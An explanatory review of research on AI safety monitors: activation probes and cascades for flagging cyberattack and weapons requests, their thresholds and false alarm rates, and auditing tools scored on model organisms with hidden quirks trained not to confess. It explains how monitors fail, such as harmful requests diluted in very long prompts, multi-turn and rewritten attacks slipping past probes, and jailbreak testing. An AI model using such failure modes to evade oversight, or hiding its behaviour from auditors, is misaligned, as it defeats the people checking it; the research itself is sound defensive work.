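Google DeepMind tested its monitors on traffic that deliberately differed from the traffic used to set their thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The findings informed the probes that Google runs in its products.

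The researchers used nine kinds of prompt. They trained the probes on some, used a smaller selection as validation data to choose the threshold, and tested on all nine. No prompt appeared in more than one split.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test | Weight of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Ordinary, long | No | No | Yes | 50 |
| Harmless cybersecurity, short | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
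| Harmless cybersecurity, several turns | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Attack, short | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Attack, several turns | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Attack, long | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Attack, with known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Attack, rewritten by a language model | No | No | Yes | 5 |

The ordinary short prompts also differed between splits. Kramár and colleagues took those for training from one Google product and those for validation and testing from another. They used only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for testing. Each long prompt combined a short request with a large amount of code from public repositories, and the ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

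### The threshold rule

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation prompts:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The error is the false positive rate for harmless prompts and the false negative rate for attacks. The weights *w* are 50 for ordinary prompts, 5 for attacks and 2 for harmless cybersecurity prompts. They are based on a judgment that a monitor should almost never flag ordinary users but may sometimes flag a harmless security question.

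The validation split contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so in practice the rule minimised 50 × false positive rate + 5 × false negative rate. Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if it catches more than ten extra percentage points of attacks for each extra point of false positives. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, one point of false positives is about 10,000 false alarms per million requests, while ten points of attacks is only ten requests. The rule would therefore accept nearly 1,000 more false alarms to catch one more attack. The weights alone don't show this ratio, because it also depends on how rare attacks are. Whether it is reasonable depends on the harm an attack could do and on what happens after an alert.

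The researchers had originally given attacks a weight of 1, and changed it to 5 because the probes missed so many. These are the results for the design they eventually selected:

| Weight of a missed attack | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 0.21% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

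The larger weight roughly halved the misses on short attacks and more than tripled the false alarms on both kinds of ordinary prompt. The threshold may not account for all of this, because the choice of weight could also change which training run was kept. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the run with the lowest weighted error on the validation prompts. That run was often much worse on the test prompts than the best of the 100, and they suggest that a better mix of validation prompts might help.

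### Why a harmful request disappears in a long prompt

A probe scores every token, and the monitor has to combine, or pool, these scores into one. The simplest method is to take their mean. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = 0.2, which raises an alert. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request leaves the mean at almost exactly −1. The probe gives the harmful tokens the same scores in both prompts, but in the longer one the surrounding code almost entirely determines the mean.

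An attention probe uses a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small MLP has processed it. The learned vector q determines how much weight the token gets, and v determines its score. The full probe adds up several such averages, each with its own q and v. The attention probe still missed 87.9% of long attacks, compared with 10.0% of short ones, even though it can learn to give most of the weight to suspicious tokens.

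The weights are finite, so enough ordinary text can still outweigh the request. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request has 99.6% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 2.2% in the long one, which then scores about −0.87. For the request to have half the total weight in the long prompt, each harmful token would need about 45,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, and training on short prompts does not teach the probe to make the difference that large.

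Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the AI chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving them in and out.

### Pooling with a maximum, and its false alarms

The solution that takes less compute is to train on short prompts but pool token scores so that ordinary text can't dilute the high ones. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe takes the highest token score for each of several learned vectors and adds these maximums. Their Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe calculates an attention-weighted average in every ten-token window and uses the highest. They also had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results, search about 2,500 designs, and it arrived at designs resembling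 MultiMax.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Rolling means (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
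| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 vectors | 9.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The last MultiMax probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, so an alert shows little more than that the prompt is long.

A maximum causes this problem because a longer prompt has more chances to produce one unusually high score. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-10-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 0.01% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 8.6% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but a threshold set on short prompts can still fail on long ones in this way, even if every token comes from the same kind of text. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the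 maximum helps because one odd token is no longer enough to raise an alarm.

The selected probe and the attention probe trained on long prompts had similar false alarm rates on long prompts. Some of these false alarms may therefore come from looking for a few harmful tokens among a million, whatever the pooling method. Small differences in these rates mean little, however, because the test had only 812 ordinary long prompts. The rates for the selected probe and AlphaEvolve come from about 10 and 14 false alarms, and even the attention probe's rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 0.4%.

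AlphaEvolve's result is also slightly less independent than the others because its search used some long prompts to score candidate designs, although the researchers retrained the final design on the same data as the other probes. On separate public datasets, where the training and test text came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did as well as AlphaEvolve's designs. The new methods mainly help when prompts in deployment are much longer than those in training.

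The test included changes besides length. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten. It also flagged 6.7% of short harmless cybersecurity requests, about ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. A company whose customers work in computer security would therefore see a much higher false alarm rate than the one measured on ordinary traffic.

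### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Gemini 2.5 Flash can also act as a monitor if a prompt tells it what to look for. It missed fewer of the multi-turn and rewritten attacks than the selected probe, but running it on every request costs more than 10,000 times as much. A cascade uses the language model only where the probe is uncertain. It has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the request passes.
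- If the score is above the upper threshold, the monitor flags the request.
- If the score is in between, the language model decides.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of their selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The cascade can do better than Flash alone because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. They give the share of requests passed to Flash as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. The improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide and they found the best thresholds by trying many on the test data.

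A cascade's thresholds still depend on the traffic used to set them. With the same bell curve and thresholds at 1.5 and 3 standard deviations above the harmless mean, the language model receives 6.5% of harmless requests and the probe flags 0.13% by itself. If harmless scores rise by one standard deviation, those shares increase to 28.6% and 2.3%. The language model can clear most of the extra requests it receives, but the cost of running it more than quadruples, and it never receives the ones the probe flags directly. Sending every suspicious request to the language model would let it check those too.

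### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) were separate language models that read the text going into and out of Claude and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. A later paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes did about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored, with almost no extra computation, and suggested using probes as a first stage.

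Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the version built for production. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout each exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange too. The final score combines the two, with each score expressed as log odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

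The probe's score still counts alongside the classifier's because the two tend to make different mistakes. In an earlier test on recorded jailbreak attempts, averaging their scores worked better than using either score alone, and better than averaging the scores of two classifiers that read only text.

Anthropic ran the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the classifier cleared about 99% of the requests it received. A probe that refused requests by itself at the same threshold would have been unusable, because it would have refused about 5.5% of traffic.

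The 0.05% includes any correct flags, so if harmful requests are rare, it is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate. It can be calculated without labels, but it is an average over all users. If biology research made up 1% of traffic and received every flag, its flag rate would be 5%. An earlier comparison by Cunningham and colleagues gives some reason to expect this kind of concentration. They set the thresholds of an earlier probe and of text classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

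Production figures also show how well thresholds set on WildChat carry over:

| System | Threshold setting | Refused in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.1% of WildChat for the larger one alone | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Not comparable | 0.050% |

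Refusal rates were lower in production than on WildChat, so WildChat was a cautious reference here. But a developer can't convert a WildChat rate into a production rate with a single multiplier, because of the two systems set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat as a whole, one refused nearly twice as much production traffic as the other.

The table also makes the headline improvement look smaller. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and two systems without probes refused less than the final one. The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces computation. The final system added 3.5% as much computation as the older design, compared with 27.8% for the cascade without a probe. It also best resisted attacks by hired testers, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

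### Later disclosures

Other developers have since described similar arrangements. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at "Layer 0" of its internal traffic monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

Reflection AI, which develops a model called Beam, has published more detailed rates. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent probe on more than a million labelled chunks of conversations in which models worked as agents. A recurrent probe updates a running summary at every token, so its score can reflect what came earlier. The researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless validation conversations, which were a mixture of deployment data, synthetic conversations and data from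 two vendors. They then kept the threshold fixed:

| Source of test conversations | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2.5% | 97.8% |
| Deployment | 6.9% | 92.5% |
| Handshake (vendor) | 9.6% | 98.1% |
| Gray Swan (vendor) | 19.3% | 89.8% |
| SWE-chat, ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | – |

The four sources in the validation mixture averaged 5.4%, close to the target, but individual sources ranged from half the target to nearly four times it. The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 points. On deployment data, the probe flagged more harmless conversations and missed more harmful ones than on synthetic data. Moving the threshold could lower one of these error rates only by raising the other, so better calibration can't fix both.

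Monitors calibrated in the same way can also flag new traffic at different rates. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the validation conversations, then tested several monitors on 750 harmless single requests about cybersecurity. Their probe flagged 2.0% of the requests, while Kimi K3, a language model used as a text monitor, flagged 0.13%, so its threshold could have been lower on these requests. Across false positive rates below 10%, the language model did slightly better than the probe on these requests, but the probe did much better on chunks of long agent conversations.

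A false positive rate also depends on what the developer counts as one case. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations but 10.8% of harmless chunks. One would expect a lower rate for chunks, since a single flagged chunk is enough to flag a conversation. The rate was higher because many harmless chunks, such as refusals, came from conversations that also contained something harmful. The probe flagged 21% of those chunks, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless conversations. The researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful conversations, and many appeared to contain harmful material that the labelling model had missed, so part of the 10.8% may be due to labelling errors.

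## Whether results on test models carry over to ordinary conversations

A developer can score a monitor on labelled requests, but a tool meant to reveal unknown problems in a model is harder to score because nobody has a list of the right answers. Researchers therefore make test models, often called model organisms, by fine-tuning an ordinary model until it has a hidden quirk, such as false beliefs about baking. They then check whether an auditor, usually another language model, identifies the quirk more often with the tool than without it.

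The test models are also a reference distribution, made up of models instead of texts. A tool's success rate on these models measures how well it works on quirks that researchers trained into them using a particular method. Problems that arise in ordinary training may look quite different inside a model.

### Comparing two models on the same text

Several of the most successful tools compare a test model with the model it came from. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this in four steps:

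1. Run both models on the same 10,000 pretraining texts.
2. Record the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
3. At each position, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the texts.
4. Decode the average. The logit lens turns it into a list of words. Patchscope, a related method, inserts it into a prompt made of repeated tokens and records which token the model predicts next. Researchers can also use the average as a steering vector and read what the model writes.

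This average comes from running two models on one set of web text, whereas a mean-difference direction comes from running one model on two sets of text. Anything both models do equally with the web text cancels. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector of length 0.5 to the activations on every text, and another of length 50 on one text in 10,000. In the average, the first vector keeps its full length, but the second shrinks to 0.005. The method is therefore much better at finding changes that are always present than rare ones, even when the rare ones are larger.

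### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Minder and colleagues examined 33 test models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Even on web texts unrelated to the models' quirks, 20–80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were related to those quirks. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, and its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

An auditor based on GPT-5 saw the decoded differences and could send five prompts to each model. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the test models. An auditor without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

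Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a model whose fine-tuning documents are all about cakes can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tried, so the constant signal had been helping on those documents. Loss on pretraining text fell in two of the three models and rose slightly in the third, about as much as it did for control directions.

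The control was the difference between two random activations from chat data. A purely random vector might point in a direction that later layers ignore, which would make any real direction look important by comparison.

Adding one unrelated web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, no auditor averaged more than 2 out of 5. But adding web text could also weaken the quirk, as in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest amount removed the trace but also made the model express the false facts less. Broad fine-tuning in the style of ordinary chat training left little or no trace, which suggests that the 91% is due more to narrow training than to the power of the method.

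### The training method can decide the result

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same quirk into models in different ways. They made 61 test models from two small ones, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three harmless quirks: false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

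They used three basic methods, each with and without unrelated data: fine-tuning on conversations that show the quirk, fine-tuning on synthetic documents that convey it, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In a seventh method, integrated DPO, they put the quirk into less than 2.5% of OLMo's original DPO training data, which is closer to how a quirk might arise in a real model. They also made 96 "students" by fine-tuning a clean model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk.

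A stronger quirk is easier to find, so they adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. Most were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. Their four tools were steering, the logit and Jacobian lenses, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These are average success rates with the oracles:

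| Test models | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained models | 5.6% |

The ranking of the other training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. New training data also made the submarine quirk harder to find, even when the training method and the strength of the quirk stayed the same.

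Szablewski and colleagues estimated a noise floor to see how much of a score could be error. They applied the judge for one quirk to models that had a different quirk, where any success must be false. They fitted a t-distribution to these scores and used the upper end of its 95% confidence interval as the floor. For the oracles, the floor was 2.7–6.4% at one layer and zero at another, and nearly all the false successes came from a single prompt about a dystopian future of intelligent machines. The 5.6% for students of DPO-trained models is below the highest of these floors, so some of those successes may be false too. Many logit-lens scores fell below their own floor, and sparse autoencoders were so noisy that the researchers left them out of the main results.

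Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with the oracles, it lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, who kept the number of fine-tuning documents fixed and let the quirk weaken. Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk's strength fixed and measured activation differences on chat data instead of web text. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but neither study tested them separately.

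Training also mattered in a much larger model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each and trained them not to confess. For versions fine-tuned on synthetic documents, tools that read or alter activations raised an auditor's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. For versions fine-tuned on conversations, success stayed at about 34%. When the researchers used a stronger method of training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The best tool overall had a helper model write many openings for the test model to continue, and didn't use activations. It raised success across all the models from 35.5% to 58.0%.

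### Test models can also be damaged

Narrow fine-tuning can harm a model's general abilities, which may make a tool look worse than it is. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two cake-baking models that both showed their quirk 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. Across 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge and chat quality. But among medical models with a planted gender bias, the Jacobian lens revealed less about the bias in those with better chat quality.

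Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default, but Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the quirk. The medical models had almost no readable traces even without chat data, so they did not need it, and adding it made their written reasoning less like the original model's.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found another sign of damage by asking models the same question several times. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, while fine-tuned test models typically did.

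### Fine-tuning effects and run-to-run variation

A comparison of two models also needs a reference for how large a difference would be if someone simply repeated the training. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this for Qwen3-1.7B. They ran each model on 500 texts from the Pile and used sparse autoencoders to list the 10,000 pairs of latents, one from layer 14 and one from layer 22, that were most active together. The distance between two models is

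distance = 1 − (pairs on both lists) / (pairs on either list)

They trained several copies with each method, changing the random seed:

| Training method | Distance between reruns | Distance from original | Farther from original than any two reruns are apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
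| Light reinforcement learning | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, clearly changed the model by more than a rerun would, but the distance between two reruns was still more than half the distance from either one to the original. Direct preference optimization (DPO) was at the edge of its range, with three of four runs outside it at both 12 and 60 steps. The reinforcement learning improved the model at its task but had no detectable effect on this measure.

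A few reruns can't provide strong statistical evidence, however large the effect. If fine-tuning changed the model no more than a rerun does, the original would be equivalent to another rerun, and each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to be the one that stands out. So k reruns can't give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), which is 0.2 for four reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 copies with supervised fine-tuning, and all of them fell outside the range, giving a p-value of at most 1/21.

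The measurement itself also varied. Building the same list on a different type of GPU could change it about as much as a rerun did, so the researchers withdrew an earlier finding about DPO.

Szablewski and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the order of the training data barely affected how easy a quirk was to find. The results are compatible, because a quirk can stay equally easy to find while many individual pairs of latents change. Chen and colleagues' reruns also used different random starting values for the small set of added weights that they trained.

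The study provides little evidence about ordinary conversations. The supervised training used only 900 examples of function calling, so the signature it left may be the kind of trace that Minder and colleagues describe. On prompts from the function-calling task itself, the method was too noisy to detect even supervised fine-tuning.

### Predicting what a model does in real conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation-based tools on behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the target models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B. About 91% of the prompts came from WildChat, and the rest involved system prompts or tools.

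For each of 4,714 prompts, they collected 30 responses from the target. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways to find the cause, collecting 30 new responses each time. In one case, Gemma was asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

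The researchers turned these experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped claims that fell in between. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results that didn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma and 1,497 for Qwen.

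A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each conversation and claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder with labelled latents, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in prose. The researchers chose these tools because they had worked in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. They excluded steering and other interventions because using them would be too close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict.

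None of the tools helped. These are the AUROCs for Gemma, including two other predictors that the researchers tried as a check:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

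The result was the same for Qwen, and several other checks didn't change it:

- Allowing 2 or 10 tool calls instead of 5, or showing 16 or 64 token positions per call instead of 32, changed Opus's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 relative to the conversation alone.
- Restoring all the claims that the filters had removed, for a total of 4,433 on Gemma, still showed no gain.
- Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool without finding an improvement.
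- With Qwen's reasoning mode on, the conversation alone gave a higher AUROC of 0.87, and the tools again added nothing.

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, usually towards "no effect". This lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

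### Unusual test models, weak tools or informative conversations?

Karvonen and colleagues point out that trained-in quirks differ from natural behaviour in that they often show up in the activations as something that doesn't belong. For example, if researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before the answer but absent from the prompt. The parameter names that misled Gemma were already in the prompt, so they were not out of place in the activations.

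This fits the evidence on narrow fine-tuning, but the tests differ in their task as well as their models. An auditor has to work out what the quirk is, while the predictor already has a proposed cause and effect and judges whether they are connected. A tool might help with the first task and not the second, even on the same model. Giving the prediction task to auditors of fine-tuned test models would show how much of the difference comes from the models. The contrast with earlier audits is also weaker than it seems, because activation-based tools helped little or not at all with many of the models in *AuditBench*.

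Direct evidence shows that the tools were weak at this task. The natural-language autoencoder usually described both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The causal connection may be present in the activations without the tools reporting it. Or it may lie in the model's weights, in which case a tool would have to trace the computation instead of describing its intermediate results. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

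The conversations already contained much of the information the tools provided. In a subset of the Gemma claims, hints from the natural-language autoencoder predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60 by themselves, but adding them to a prediction from the conversation raised its AUROC by only 0.001. The tools also failed to improve predictions on the harder reasoning-mode claims, even though there was room for improvement, since the predictor was unsure and its AUROC from the conversation alone was 0.78.

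Some of the remaining errors can be avoided without running the edit, though others may not be. After training on the results of earlier edits, Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour slightly better than Opus did on the unfiltered claims, by 0.015. On the filtered claims, a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen did just as well as Qwen, so the improvement apparently didn't come from introspection.

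The tools repeat information already in the conversation and report causes poorly, and these two facts together explain the result better than either does alone. The tools may still help where the conversation is less informative. Researchers could check the cause of every behaviour in this test by editing the prompt, but developers also use these tools to ask, for example, whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. No simple edit can settle that question, so researchers have no comparable set of right answers for scoring the tools.
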